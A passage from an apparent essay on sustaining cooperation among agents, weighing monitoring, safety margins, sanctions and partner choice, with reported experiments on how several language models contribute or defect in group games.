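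Monitoring isn't always worthwhile. In this example it prevents a loss of 0.018 per decision, but if only one encounter in 1,000 were with a non-complier, it would prevent a loss of just 0.0009. The agent would then do better to accept that loss than to give up 0.005 per decision to monitoring. The condition also doesn't help if *M* is 1, as it nearly is for drivers on a motorway, because the agent never meets the same non-complier again.

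The shopkeeper may also cut off honest customers by mistake. If she wrongly records 1 in 100 payments as missing and permanently cuts off anyone who appears to miss one, she will lose about 63% of her honest customers by the time each has made 100 payments. She would lose fewer if she waited for a second missed payment, but then every non-complier could skip two payments before she cut them off.

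In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, language models responded differently to defection. When an agent's five partners never contributed, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 8 of its 40 units in total and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite about 14. Both nearly stopped contributing once the target was out of reach. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed about 30 units and continued even after that point. An agent that stopped after one round without contributions from its partners would have lost at most 4. The prompt did not include a running total, so the agents had to add up the contributions themselves, and errors in doing so may explain some of the waste.

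People and language models may cooperate under different conditions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that their simulated agents responded differently from human players to neighbours' previous choices, even when overall cooperation was similar. EMIL-I-A's routine is also conditional, but in mixed populations EMIL-I-A agents kept cooperating for some time after others had begun to defect.

A safety margin can protect a group from a defection in the last round, which no such rule can do because nobody has a chance to respond. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributed slightly more than they needed to, could absorb Qwen3-235B's missing payment. At *p* = 0.9, an agent that contributes 2 extra units keeps 18 for certain. Without the extra payment, it keeps 20 if everyone pays but only 2 on average if someone skips. The margin is worthwhile if the chance of a single missed payment is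 above one in nine. The agent needs to know roughly how common non-compliers are, but it doesn't have to watch each partner.

Sanctions also let most agents avoid monitoring. Suppose inspectors check 5% of encounters and each check takes 0.02 units of effort. Checking then averages 0.001 units per encounter, so compliers keep 95% of the effort they save. If a non-complier gains 1 from each violation, a fine of more than 20 should deter it. But a fine won't deter an agent that doesn't weigh its options, and learning to avoid punishment takes time, as it did in Tzeng and colleagues' sanctioning society. The same fines would also deter people from abandoning the norm if it became obsolete. A self-driving car has few ways to sanction other drivers itself. As Karpus and colleagues point out, it can't even give them an angry look.

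Choosing partners can prevent the first loss as well as later ones, but the agent needs information about a partner before dealing with it. Kundu and colleagues gave language models a score for how similar their partner's decisions were to their own. Six of the nine models always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%. Such a rule takes very little monitoring, since the agent only has to read one number. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A non-complier that could fake a high score might therefore get their cooperation, unless someone made the effort to verify the score.
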